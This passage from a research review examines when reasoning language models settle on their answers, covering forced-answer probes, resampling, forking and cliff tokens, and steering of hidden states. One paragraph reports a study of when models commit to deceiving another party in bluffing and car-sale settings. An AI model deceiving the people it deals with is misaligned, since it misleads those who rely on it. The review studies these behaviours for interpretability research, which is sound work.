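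The boundary falls later than you would expect from Datta and colleagues' headline figures, partly because Scalena and colleagues left out chains where the model was right without reasoning. This excludes correct answers that are stable from the start, which may be common. In Datta and colleagues' multiple-choice data, the smoothed answer never changed on 67% of questions, and many of those answers were presumably correct.

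The two studies roughly agree on chains where the answer changes. Both tested GPT-OSS-20B at its medium reasoning setting. In Datta and colleagues' data, the last smoothed switch on the numeric and multiple-choice tasks came about 70% of the way through, with 28% to 31% of the model's tokens after it. Scalena and colleagues' boundary is a little earlier, at 43% to 68%, which is unsurprising because the largest jump in confidence can come before the last switch.

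Scalena and colleagues also dropped chains in which a forced answer differed from the final answer but began with the same token, because their confidence measure cannot distinguish such answers. On AIME 2025, this removed 57% of Gemma 4's 90 chains, so its early boundary on that benchmark is based on about 40 chains.

### Answers that forcing fails to bring out

A forced answer may be wrong even when the model would have reached the right one by continuing. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection—Extraction Gap*, measured how often this happens in two Qwen3 models, with thinking mode on and off, and in GPT-OSS-120B. They cut each chain at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and at each cut compared one forced answer with eight free continuations.

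For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, an answer counted as recoverable if at least six of the eight continuations were correct. After 10% of the chain, the answer was recoverable on 70% of 500 MATH problems, but the forced answer was correct on only 34%. On 208 of the problems, the free continuations recovered the answer but the forced answer was wrong. For GPT-OSS-120B at the same point, the answer was recoverable on 92% of problems and the forced answer was correct on 22%.

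In two of their examples, the forced answer was wrong even though all eight continuations were correct. One problem asks for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. The continuations from the 10% prefix all gave −50, but the forced answer was 50, and it kept the wrong sign until 80% of the way through the chain. The other problem defines f(x) = 2ˣ and asks for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))). Applying f four times gives 2, 4, 16 and then 65,536, so the answer is 256. The continuations all gave 256, but the forced answer was 4, one of the intermediate values.

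The wording of the cue also matters. Wang and Zhu tried five cues on 100 problems for each of three models. With Qwen3-32B and the same 10% prefixes, forced answers were correct 41% of the time with the best cue and 5% with the worst. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 26% and 0%. Free continuations did much better than forced answers with any of the cues, so a poor choice of cue does not explain the whole gap between them. But a study that uses only one cue may measure how well the model responds to that cue as much as which answer it favours.

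Wang and Zhu attribute the gap to a shift in the model's output distribution caused by the cue. If a* is the correct answer, c the prefix and s the cue, they show that

P_free(a*|c) − P_forced(a*|c,s) ≤ d_TV(P_free, P_forced).

Here d_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. The inequality holds whatever causes the gap, because "the answer is a*" is one such event. The cue may cause the gap, but so may the loss of the reasoning that the model would have done if it had not been forced to answer.

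Supporting their subtitle, "Models Know the Answer Before They Can Say It", requires evidence that the answer is already present at the cut, but the model can work it out from scratch during a free continuation. After 10% of the chain, Qwen3-32B's continuations on MATH averaged 2,276 tokens, slightly more than the 2,163 left in the original chains, so the model was doing about as much reasoning as it would have done without the cut.

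Wang and Zhu's control suggests that the opening contributes little. On MATH problems that Qwen3-32B could solve, it was right 89.0% of the time when it continued from the 10% prefix and 87.6% when it started afresh. On GPQA-Diamond, the 10% prefix improved the results of four model settings by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points. The fresh attempts used a majority vote and the continuations did not, so the prefix may help somewhat more than these figures show. Even so, high recoverability at 10% mostly reflects the model's ability to solve the problem.

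Wang and Zhu also replaced 30% of the tokens in a 10% prefix with random ones, and the continuations' success rate on 50 problems fell by only 2.8 points. They take this to mean that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state. But the result also fits the same explanation as before, that the model could solve the problem from the question alone.

Their "commitment fraction" is the earliest point at which the reasoning can be cut and enough free continuations still reach the correct answer. This doesn't show commitment either, because a model can meet that threshold while still needing every later step, just as it needs the carry to add 47 and 38.

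Forced answers can also be correct when full reasoning fails, as were between 9% and 16% of them on problems where all four of a model's full attempts had failed. A forced answer is therefore best read as what a particular cue produces without further reasoning. It may differ both from what the model could work out and from what it will eventually answer.

### Available answers and stable answers

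Dalton calls an answer "available" at a point in the chain if the model gives it correctly when forced to answer there, and "stable" if it is also correct at every later point. The experiment used 77 addition problems with four- or six-digit numbers and three versions of Olmo-3-7B, saved after successive stages of post-training. Each version wrote a chain for every problem, and all three versions then gave forced answers at points throughout every chain.

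In the chains that ended correctly, accuracy followed a U-shape. The models could often give the answer before any reasoning, did much worse once they had begun reasoning, and recovered near the end. A related test on 100 problems with two- or four-digit numbers shows how large the drop can be. In the table, each version continues from its own reasoning.

| Version of Olmo-3-7B | No reasoning | Two-thirds of the chain | Complete chain |
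|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 99% | 19% | 89% |
| After all post-training | 98% | 17% | 95% |

Dalton points out that an unfinished calculation may draw the model towards a partial result, such as the sum of one column, while the information it needs for the full answer is still present. The reasoning has therefore not necessarily erased the answer. The sign error and the intermediate value in Wang and Zhu's examples are similar.

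Stable answers came late. Whichever version wrote the chain and whichever version answered, at most 18.8% of chains had a stable correct answer by the halfway point, and at most 44.4% had one by 80% of the way through. This definition is strict, since a single wrong forced answer near the end means that the earlier correct answers don't count as stable. If partial results cause many of those wrong answers, some of the lateness comes from forcing an answer.

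These results complicate any measure based on the last switch. In a U-shaped chain, A₀ and Aₙ are the same correct answer, but the last switch comes near the end. Under Datta and colleagues' method, such an answer would count as settling late, although the model could have given it immediately. Scalena and colleagues would have excluded the chain, because the model was right without reasoning. Some of the many switches on numeric problems may therefore occur because partial results temporarily replace an answer the model could already give.

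Wrong answers can settle early too. Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) studied this in *The Image Still Has a Say* using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. For multiple-choice questions the model had answered wrongly after a chain of thought, they scored every option after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the reasoning. They counted an error as settled once the model's eventual wrong choice ranked first and stayed first at every later checkpoint. On average across five sets of questions, 33.8% of the errors had settled by the midpoint.

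So about two-thirds of the errors had not settled by then, and in the rest the lead may have been small. At the start, the correct option's score averaged 0.285 and the wrong one's 0.268. After a quarter of the reasoning, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266. Because the sample contains only errors, the wrong option was bound to be ahead by the end. The scores therefore show when it took the lead, but not how often early reasoning steers the model to a wrong answer. The analysis used only five checkpoints, so it could also have missed brief changes between them.

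### Settled from the start or partway through

As with the answer probes, early stability depends mostly on whether the model can give the answer without reasoning. Datta and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models and two reasoning settings of GPT-OSS-20B. After smoothing, the answer stayed the same throughout for 59% to 73% of multiple-choice questions, 96% to 100% of tool choices, and 13% to 38% of numeric questions. Partial results may lower the numeric figures, while recording only the first token may raise them.

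Datta and colleagues say that when the answer changes, it typically does so early. But in Qwen3-4B's chains with at least one smoothed switch, the last switch came on average about 57% of the way through on multiple-choice problems and 48% on numeric ones. That agrees better with Scalena and colleagues' results for GPT-OSS-20B than with their results for Gemma 4, whose boundary comes much earlier.

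None of this shows that the first few tokens settle the answer. If every forced answer from A₀ onwards is the same, the question alone was enough to make the model favour that answer before it wrote anything. If the answer changes, the last change usually comes well after the opening. Datta et al. and Scalena et al. cut only at the ends of sentences, so they could not have seen a change within the first four tokens. They also did not test whether different openings to the same question lead to different final answers.

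## Resampling from a fixed opening

Resampling can show where the model would have ended up from a given opening, which forcing an answer cannot do because it interrupts the model. The experimenter keeps the question X and the first t tokens R of a chain of thought, samples many continuations, and counts the final answers A. The counts estimate P(A|X,R), the distribution of answers from that opening. Sampling from the question alone estimates P(A|X), and the difference between the two distributions is the effect of the opening.

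Resampling from a fixed opening is the most direct test of whether the opening determines the outcome. Like a within-question test, it holds difficulty constant, and it needs neither a trained probe nor an answer cue. The comparison is also causal, because a language model's next token depends only on the text before it, whether the model wrote that text or the experimenter pasted it in.

Suppose a model solves a problem in half of its rollouts. If continuations from one opening are right 95% of the time and those from another only 5%, the opening nearly settles the outcome. If every opening leads to a right answer 50% of the time, no probe can predict success from the opening better than chance. Between these extremes, the success rates limit how accurate any prediction from the opening can be. With two equally common openings that succeed 60% and 40% of the time, even the best predictor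 that sees only the opening has a within-question AUROC of 0.60.

The answer distributions from all the openings must average out to the distribution from the question:

P(A|X) = Σ_R P(R|X) × P(A|X,R).

A model that usually solves a question can therefore only rarely start with an opening that almost always leads to failure. If it succeeds in 90% of rollouts, at most one rollout in nine can begin with an opening from which its success rate is 10% or lower.

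### Sampling error

If the true success rate from a prefix is p, the standard error of an estimate from n rollouts is √(p(1 − p)/n). The error is largest at p = 0.5, where the outcome is most uncertain. The table lists the standard error for that case.

| Rollouts per prefix | Standard error of one rate | Standard error of the difference between two rates |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
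| 30 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 128 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A true difference of 20 percentage points between two openings is smaller than one standard error with 8 rollouts from each, but larger than two standard errors with 64 from each.

Searching for turning points makes the problem worse. If an experimenter estimates the success rate after each of 500 tokens and reports the largest change, that change will be large even if the true rate stays constant. Estimating the change again with fresh rollouts at the chosen position corrects for this.

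### Forking tokens

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) used resampling to look for "forking tokens", single tokens that change the outcome. They had GPT-3.5 write one response to each question. At every position in the response, they took each next token with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from it. This took about a million tokens per question, so they studied only about 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

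In one example, the model had to identify an American actress born on a certain date. For the first 33 tokens, the most common final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. At the 34th token, the model began to name Mia Sara, who was born on the same day of a different year, and from then on nearly all continuations gave Sara as the answer. The outcome stayed open until the model made this factual error partway through.

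A statistical model found at least one abrupt change in 63% of the problems that ask for the last letters of four names, 27% to 43% of the mathematics and knowledge questions, and 7% of the stories. It found none in the coin-flip puzzles. On three of the four mathematics and knowledge tasks, most changes came in the middle of the response. Some fell on tokens that seem trivial, such as an opening parenthesis.

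An estimate from thirty rollouts is noisy, and Bigelow and colleagues probably made it noisier by weighting each sampled continuation by its probability. Ordinary sampling already draws likely continuations more often, so with the added weighting a few of them could dominate the estimate.

In their follow-up, *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) resampled chains of thought from two eight-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions. They used 200 rollouts per next-token option at each position, and 1,000 for two questions. The answer distribution seemed to jump from token to token with few rollouts, but with hundreds it was nearly flat or drifted slowly almost everywhere. Most of the apparent movement had therefore been sampling noise.

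The distance between repeated estimates shrank almost exactly in proportion to 1/√n, as it must when rollouts are independent. The smoothness of the curves across positions is more informative, because it shows that most single tokens barely affect the answer.

Some forks remained. In 35 questions, the distribution of outcomes shifted by more than 0.15 in total variation distance between neighbouring positions, and in 21 of these it shifted by more than 0.20. A shift of 0.20 is about four standard errors with 200 rollouts, so chance can explain few of the larger shifts. The continuations were at most 400 tokens for one model and 1,536 for the other, and longer reasoning might behave differently.

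In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) used resampling to study whether a model deceives another party. Their five settings include a card game that rewards bluffing and a used-car sale in which the seller knows of hidden defects. For each starting state, they kept one honest and one deceptive chain of thought, so the starting state alone did not determine the outcome. They then sampled 50 continuations from selected sentence boundaries.

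They call a sentence a "commitment juncture" if it changes the rate of deception by more than 0.3, about three standard errors. A rise from 0.2 to 0.55 would qualify, so the answer can still depend on the reasoning that follows. Across four reasoning models, 16% to 58% of the deceptive chains contained a sharp rise, and 21% to 71% of the honest ones contained a sharp fall. The first such sentence came, on average, 52% to 67% of the way through the reasoning. In the other chains, the rate may have drifted gradually or favoured the eventual outcome from the start. The search focused on the places where the estimated rate jumped most, which exaggerates the size of the jumps.

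### A wrong first step

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, argue that errors at the start of a chain do the most damage. They sampled 64 chains for each of 60 problems from the AIME competition, using R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B. They defined the first step as everything before the first "Alternatively", a word that often marks a change of approach. They counted a first step as right if the model gave the right answer when forced to answer at that point.

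Dropping the problems that a model always or never solved left 38 for the first model and 37 for the second. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, chains with a wrong first step reached the correct answer 40 percentage points less often than chains with a correct first step. The difference was 43 points on the hardest problems (those the model solved up to 33% of the time) and 33 points on the easiest (those it solved more than 67% of the time). Across all the problems, the correlation between a correct first step and a correct final answer was 0.60.

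Difficulty must account for some of the correlation, because a hard problem makes both the first step and the final answer more likely to be wrong. But it can't explain all of the difference within the bands. If difficulty were the only link, the success rates after right and wrong first steps would both be averages of the success rates of problems in the same band. In the hardest band, those range from just above 0% to 33%, so the difference would be less than 33 points, but it was 43. In the easiest band, a difference of 33 points would require nearly every right first step to come from problems the model almost always solves, and nearly every wrong one from problems it solves about two-thirds of the time. The first step therefore contains information about the attempt beyond the problem's difficulty.

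But these first steps are much longer than the openings in David's experiment. A sample of wrong first steps from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 1,355 tokens, enough for a complete attempt at a problem. The same sampling suggests that about one chain in six never used the word "Alternatively". If Liao and colleagues kept such chains in the main analysis, the "first step" in those chains was all of the reasoning, so its answer would almost automatically match the final one.

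Liao and colleagues also did not resample from each first step, so the 40 points come from comparing different chains rather than measuring how often the model recovers. Their benchmark LaBoR comes closer to measuring recovery, by having a model continue from a wrong first step that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote for a hard competition problem. Seven of the eight models tested did worse than when they started from the question alone, but only by 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points, or two to six of the 53 problems. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, did no worse. The drops were this small even though Liao and colleagues had removed first steps from which either of two smaller models recovered, which should have made the remaining ones unusually damaging. But scores had less room to fall on such hard problems, since the best was 47.2%.

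Planting a wrong result caused a much larger drop in accuracy. Liao and colleagues took the text of a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, changed any remaining mention of it by 1 or 10, and put the text at the start of the reasoning. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was then right 28.5% of the time, compared with 94.8% when the number was left unchanged. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 37.0% and 71.4%. This shows that a model often fails to correct a wrong result at the end of otherwise sound working, but a natural opening rarely contains so much of the solution.

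### The very first token

*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* fixes only the first token, the shortest possible opening, and lets the model sample the rest as usual. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, the most likely first token had an average probability of 0.653, and the twentieth most likely had about 0.000013. Yet the model solved 87.69% of the problems when it started with the most likely token and 85.41% when it started with the twentieth, with similar rates for the tokens in between. Other models of up to 72 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. One exception was the base version of Gemma4-31B, before post-training, whose success rate declined for less likely first tokens.

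These averages over many problems could hide effects that cancel out. An opener that raised the success rate by 10 points on half of the problems and lowered it by 10 on the rest would have no effect on the average. But the result rules out that some common openers are generally much better than others.

The first token has a much larger effect on how long the model reasons. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These models usually begin with "Okay", "Alright", "First" or "To". Chains that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer on average, even when the experimenters chose the first token.

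They then tested whether the opener acts only through the text that immediately follows it. They took the first 200 tokens of chains that began with "Okay" or "Alright", changed only the first token, and let the model continue. The table shows the GSM8K results of changing that token to "First".

| Model | Tokens still to write, original | Tokens still to write, "First" | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, "First" |
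|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1,461 | 525 | 88.6% | 86.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,019 | 347 | 94.8% | 94.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1,348 | 666 | 89.0% | 85.9% |

Changing the first word while keeping the next 199 tokens identical cut the remaining reasoning by half or more, but lowered accuracy by at most about three points. Conversely, when the 1.5B model's chains began with "First" or "To", changing that word to "Okay" raised the remaining length from 48 to 510 tokens and accuracy from 74.1% to 75.4%. Liu and colleagues traced much of the effect to a few later positions where the model attends strongly to the first token. Blocking that attention reduced the difference in length between "First" and "Okay" by 51% to 96%.

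An effect on length can look like an effect on correctness. With a 512-token limit like David's, a model that starts with "Okay" is more likely to reach the limit before finishing, so a probe on the first four tokens could predict "success" by detecting the opener. The opener may also explain some of the genuine early signal that Bulut found in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the models in the table. In two of the three problems where a probe could identify failed attempts from the first tokens, those attempts were unusually short.

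Openings with more content can determine how a model solves a problem. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used the Countdown numbers puzzle, for which a program can list every solution. For example, one group of solutions for making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 starts with "4 ×" and another with "5 −". As reinforcement learning made a 3-billion-parameter model more accurate, the model used fewer of the available solutions, and most of this loss of variety was in how its solutions began.

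Zhou and Li then gave the trained model openings it seldom chose, such as "Let me try: 4 *". The model solved the puzzle that way in 21.2% of attempts, compared with 1.8% without the supplied opening. Its overall success rate was about 29%, so these solutions were not much harder for it than its usual ones. The opening had a strong effect on which solution the model found, but much less on whether it could find one.

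### Turning points later in the chain

In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for single tokens after which a model becomes much less likely to reach the right answer. They had each of seven models generate one chain for each of 230 mathematics problems, then ran 64 rollouts from every position to estimate the success rate there. A token counts as a cliff if the estimate drops by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling error. The drop must therefore be at least 0.18, or about 0.24 when the rate is near 0.5.

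In one of their examples, Llama-3.1-8B factorises 1,092 and writes a second 7 where it needs a 3, after which most continuations are wrong. To confirm that cliffs cause failures, they took chains that had reached a wrong answer and drew new rollouts from just before and just after the first cliff. For Llama-3.1-8B on school word problems, 60% of the rollouts from before the cliff were right, compared with 23% of those from after it. Because the rollouts were new, the difference can't come from picking positions where the first estimates dropped by chance.

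Many individual cliffs are doubtful, however. Suppose the model gives the next token probability q. The success rate before that token is an average over all possible next tokens, which implies

rate before − rate after ≤ (1 − q) × (1 − rate after).

A token with a probability above 99% can therefore lower the true success rate by at most one percentage point. Yet 48% of Qwen3-8B's cliffs and 22% of Llama-3.1-8B's occur at such tokens. Those drops must come from sampling error or from some difference between the rollouts and the original generation.

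By a rough estimate from the published figures, about seven in ten of Qwen3-8B's cliffs are false, and about a third of Llama-3.1-8B's. The estimate assumes that false cliffs are equally likely on every kind of token. It uses the share of tokens that are near-certain, which is 69% in Qwen3-8B's chains and 67% in Llama-3.1-8B's. The margin allows for the error in one comparison, but each chain involves hundreds of comparisons. If the true rate stayed at 0.5, there would be about one false cliff every 300 tokens.

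Only 358 of the 1,610 chains contained a cliff, even counting the false ones. Of those 358, 32.4% still ended with the right answer, so a sharp drop is often reversible. In one chain, Qwen3-4B's success rate fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at the first cliff and from 0.44 to 0.16 at the second, then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic.

In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared alternative next tokens at points where the model was especially uncertain what to write next. Their main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B and one such point in each of 500 mathematics problems of intermediate difficulty. They ran 128 rollouts from every token with a probability of at least 1%, about five tokens per point. The success rates of the best and worst tokens differed by 7.3 percentage points on average.

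That difference is small, and sampling error alone could produce one about as large. If five tokens all had a true success rate of 0.5, the best and worst estimates from 128 rollouts each would differ by about 10 points on average, or about 6 points if the true rate were 0.9. Some of the differences must be real, though, because linear probes on the hidden state at each candidate token ranked the candidates better than chance on problems outside the probes' training data. Yang and colleagues also used the probes to choose tokens during generation, which improved the success rate.

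Subhnil and colleagues asked when a wrong chain stops being recoverable. They divided the chains of two Qwen3 models into steps of at least 400 tokens and ran 8 or 16 rollouts from many of the step boundaries. They called a problem a capability gap if the success rate never exceeded about 10% at any boundary, including the bare question. They called a chain a near miss if the success rate was still above that level at the last boundary. The remaining wrong chains were recoverable at first but not after a particular step.

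Subhnil and colleagues found that capability gaps accounted for more than half of the wrong chains. On those problems, failure was already likely given the question alone, so the opening had little effect on the outcome. Chains that became unrecoverable partway through usually did so late.

The definition of recoverability may exaggerate how late a chain of thought can still recover. A step counts as recoverable if the success rate is above 10% there or at any later boundary, and one success in eight rollouts is enough. If the true rate at each of ten later boundaries were only 2%, there would still be an 80% chance of at least one success among the 80 rollouts. Subhnil and colleagues reduced this problem by running 16 rollouts at some boundaries, where a single success falls below the 10% threshold.

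Their probes did no better than a simple rule based on the chain's length at locating the step where recovery was lost. For the smaller model, a probe trained to find this step did worse than the rule in all ten runs. For the larger model, the correctness probe rated 81% of these chains at least 50% likely to be right at their final step, compared with 47% of the near misses. A probe can therefore predict the outcome fairly well but be poor at showing when the reasoning went wrong.

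### Comparing a prefix with a fresh start

Success often becomes more likely as a chain gets longer. This may be because the prefix contains useful progress, or only because the remaining work now fits within the token limit. Bulut distinguishes these explanations by comparing continuations with fresh attempts that get the same total number of tokens.

The experiment ran Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B on 89 MATH problems, which makes 178 cases. Bulut cut one chain per case at points from 16 to 8,192 tokens and sampled four continuations from each cut, with up to 1,024 tokens of further reasoning. A case passed the threshold when at least three of the four were right at two successive cuts. Bulut also ran four fresh attempts at each of four limits from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. The advantage of a prefix of t tokens is

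advantage(t) = success rate from the prefix − success rate of a fresh start with t + 1,024 tokens.

In the first group of problems, some of Ministral's chains had apparent breakthroughs, points after which continuations suddenly succeeded, because the continuations were limited in length. When Bulut raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, continuations from the first 16 tokens could solve the same problems. The later text had only shortened the work that remained. The table shows how the 178 cases divide.

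| Result | Ministral-3 3B | Gemma-4 E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable from the first 16 tokens or fewer | 17 | 26 |
| Solvable by a fresh start with 4,096 tokens | 33 | 4 |
| Solvable only from the last cut | 8 | 0 |
| Solvable from a later cut, without a clear advantage | 2 | 3 |
| Depends on the prefix | 0 | 1 |
| Not solvable from any cut within the limit | 29 | 55 |

A case counts as dependent on the prefix only if the advantage is at least 0.5 and a fresh start with 4,096 tokens usually fails. One of the 178 cases met both conditions, with a prefix of 896 tokens. Such cases may be more common than this suggests, because 84 of the 178 never passed the threshold and so could not qualify. The experiment also made only four attempts per estimate, so it could have missed many smaller advantages.

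Four of the cases in the first row also showed an advantage of at least 0.5 from prefixes of 16 tokens or fewer. They are the experiment's only evidence that a very short opening helps, and they may be due to chance. If the prefix made no difference and the true success rate were 0.5, comparing two sets of four attempts would still show a success rate of at least 75% and an advantage of at least 0.5 about one time in eight.

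Long prefixes do help. Bulut examined 13 of Ministral's cases in which continuations passed the threshold only at the last cut. In the nine where fresh attempts could be matched exactly on total tokens, continuing always beat restarting, with a median advantage of 0.31. Some of that advantage reflects selection, since Bulut chose these cases because continuing had worked. In 11 of the 13, a fresh start reached the same threshold at the largest limit tested, so the prefix had mostly saved the model work that it could have done again.

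Bulut also looked at 148 partial chains whose first four continuations included both right and wrong answers. After four more continuations, 55 of the chains had at most two right answers out of eight, 38 had at least six, and 55 (37%) had three to five. The four new continuations were not used to select the chains, and for 58% of the chains they again included both right and wrong answers. Many partial chains thus leave success undecided, though some of this uncertainty may come from the 1,024-token limit rather than from the reasoning.

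These results are evidence that a model doesn't usually need a lucky opening to succeed. They provide less evidence about unlucky openings, because Bulut looked for prefixes that do better than a fresh start and did not classify those that do worse. LaBoR suggests that models can often recover from a wrong first step on problems they could otherwise solve. The cliff tokens suggest that a single error can do more damage, but a model can't make that error until it reaches the relevant calculation. Most of the sharp changes come well after the first few tokens, as does the commitment boundary found with forced answers.

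None of these studies directly tests the four-token openings in David's experiment. A suitable test would take 20 such openings for each question and sample 64 continuations from each. If the openings made no difference and the true success rate were 0.5, sampling error alone would give the 20 estimates a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the true rates varied between openings with a standard deviation of 0.10, the estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.12. For a first test that requires less compute, researchers could take the 256 attempts per problem that Bulut used to reconstruct David's probe, group them by their first four tokens, and compare the groups' success rates.

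## Altering the model's state or its text to see whether the answer moves

Resampling shows which answers a model reaches from a given opening, but only through reasoning it was likely to write anyway. To test whether the answer depends on that reasoning, as it did on the carry in the 47 + 38 example, an experimenter has to edit the chain of thought. Steering changes the hidden states to test whether the signal a probe reads affects the answer.

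### From a readable signal to one the model uses

*COMPASS* (2026) uses attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, to explain why a readable signal may have no effect on the output. For any head, subtracting its average output in wrong attempts from its average output in right ones gives a direction, even if the head has no effect on what the model writes.

Steering adds such a direction to the hidden states while the model generates. For a yes-or-no question, the usual choice is the mean-difference vector

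w = μ_yes − μ_no,

where μ_yes is the average hidden state before the model answers "yes" and μ_no is the average before it answers "no". The experimenter replaces a hidden state h with h + αw. The number α sets the strength, and its sign sets the direction of the push.

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 4) for "no". Then w, the "yes" average minus the "no" average, is (2, −3). Adding w once to the "no" average gives the "yes" average. Adding it eight times (α = 8) gives (17, −20), which is far from both.

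Any large change to the hidden states can disrupt a model, so a changed answer does not show that the direction represents the answer. Researchers therefore also steer with random vectors that have the same length as w but are orthogonal (at right angles) to it, such as (3, 2) in this example. If w changes many more answers than the random vectors do, general disruption can't be the whole explanation.

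Altering a signal that can be read from a model's state may not reliably change the answer. In the Countdown model of Nwadike and colleagues, even vectors that they had optimised to make a correct final expression more likely gave no consistent benefit when the model wrote new solutions. Correctness may be harder to steer than a yes-or-no answer, though, because pushing a state towards "correct" does not supply the missing solution.

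### Steering yes-or-no answers

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso tried this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They used five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. All five were trained to follow instructions but not specifically for long reasoning. The models judged whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

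Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe used the hidden state at the colon. Cox and colleagues computed the direction w from 500 questions per task, then scored another 500 by how closely their hidden states aligned with w.

| Task | Average gain in accuracy from reasoning | AUROC before reasoning, across models |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.99 to 1.00 |
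| Social acceptability | −0.2 points | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Sports | 9.4 points | 0.81 to 0.96 |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.69 to 0.88 |

They explain the low scores on logical deduction by arguing that reasoning helps there, and that when a model works out its answer as it writes, less of the answer can be read beforehand. This explanation fits the differences between tasks better than the differences between models. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning and had the highest AUROC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. A model that is partly guessing gives unpredictable answers whether or not it reasons.

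Reasoning can be useful even when an early prediction of the answer is nearly perfect. For Qwen 2.5 7B on anachronisms, the model's state before reasoning predicted its answer after reasoning with an AUROC of 1.000. Yet accuracy was 87.0% with reasoning and 75.2% when the prompt asked for an immediate answer, so the two sets of answers must differ on at least 11.8% of the questions.

Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered it towards the wrong answer, at strengths from 2 to 20. In every model and task, steering with w changed more answers than steering with random orthogonal vectors. The difference was largest in the 7B and 9B models, because random vectors affected them less. In the other models, random vectors often changed about half of the answers at high strength, as guessing would. Very strong steering left many outputs with no readable answer,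 so most tests ended before the maximum strength.

Cox and colleagues argue that steering does more than degrade the model's reasoning, because degradation would make random vectors about as effective as w. They also note that the steered models sometimes wrote a false premise that supported the new answer, which they call confabulation. One steered answer, for example, relied on the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. A model whose reasoning had broken down would be unlikely to produce false premises that fit its conclusion.

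Cox and colleagues' own data also show plenty of degradation. A language model classified the steered answers, and the researchers later drew a random sample of 200 to check its consistency. On the first pass, it had labelled 47 of these as confabulation. In another 108, the premises were false and the conclusion did not follow from them, as one would expect from damaged reasoning. The comparison with random vectors is therefore the stronger reply.

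In another 40 of the 200, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. One model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit and that papayas cost more, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. Cox and colleagues use such cases to answer a different objection, that steering changes the written reasoning, which then changes the answer. In these cases, the answer changed even though the reasoning stayed correct.

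But Cox and colleagues added the vector at every token after the prompt, including the answer tokens. The vector could therefore have pushed the model towards "implausible" as it wrote the answer, regardless of its state before the reasoning. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins. The steering is also unnaturally strong. By their formula, even the weakest setting moves each hidden state by twice the distance between the average "yes" and "no" states. The experiment shows that a direction found before the reasoning can influence the answer, but not that the model's initial state had already determined it.

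They also tested a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. Its AUROC before reasoning exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even on that task, steering had a negligible effect on its answers compared with random vectors. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models' answers depend more on the text they write. Steering may also suit GPT-OSS-20B badly because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, left the model out of their steering experiments because they thought this design required a different technique.

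### Steering tool calls

Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied whether a model calls a tool, such as a weather service, or replies without one. On two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, linear probes predicted this choice before the first reasoning token, with an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark pairs and above 0.90 in the other. About 5% of the way through the reasoning, the AUROC dipped, but it was close to 1 by the end.

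The early prediction matched the prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, so a substantial minority of decisions could still have changed. The prompt also reveals much of the choice, because it lists the available tools, and in When2Call that list is sometimes empty. Without a text-only classifier for comparison, it is hard to know how much of the signal reflects a decision and how much reflects the request itself.

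Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the model with the mean difference between states that preceded a tool call and states that did not. The table shows the share of 100 decisions that changed at the highest steering strength.

| Model and benchmark | Strength (α) | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 12 | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 12 | 26% | 53% |
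| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 12 | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 30 | 58% | 79% |

Their abstract gives a range of 7% to 79%, although the rate was as low as 3% at the weakest setting. As a control, they steered with a vector for an unrelated distinction, between true and false statements in a logic task, and it changed no decisions. This is a better control than a random vector because the direction corresponds to a distinction the model represents.

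In one example, a user writes "play baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. The probe gives a tool call a probability of 0.16. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explains that it can't play the song. With steering, it reasons that the user might want the volume tool and sets the volume to 100.

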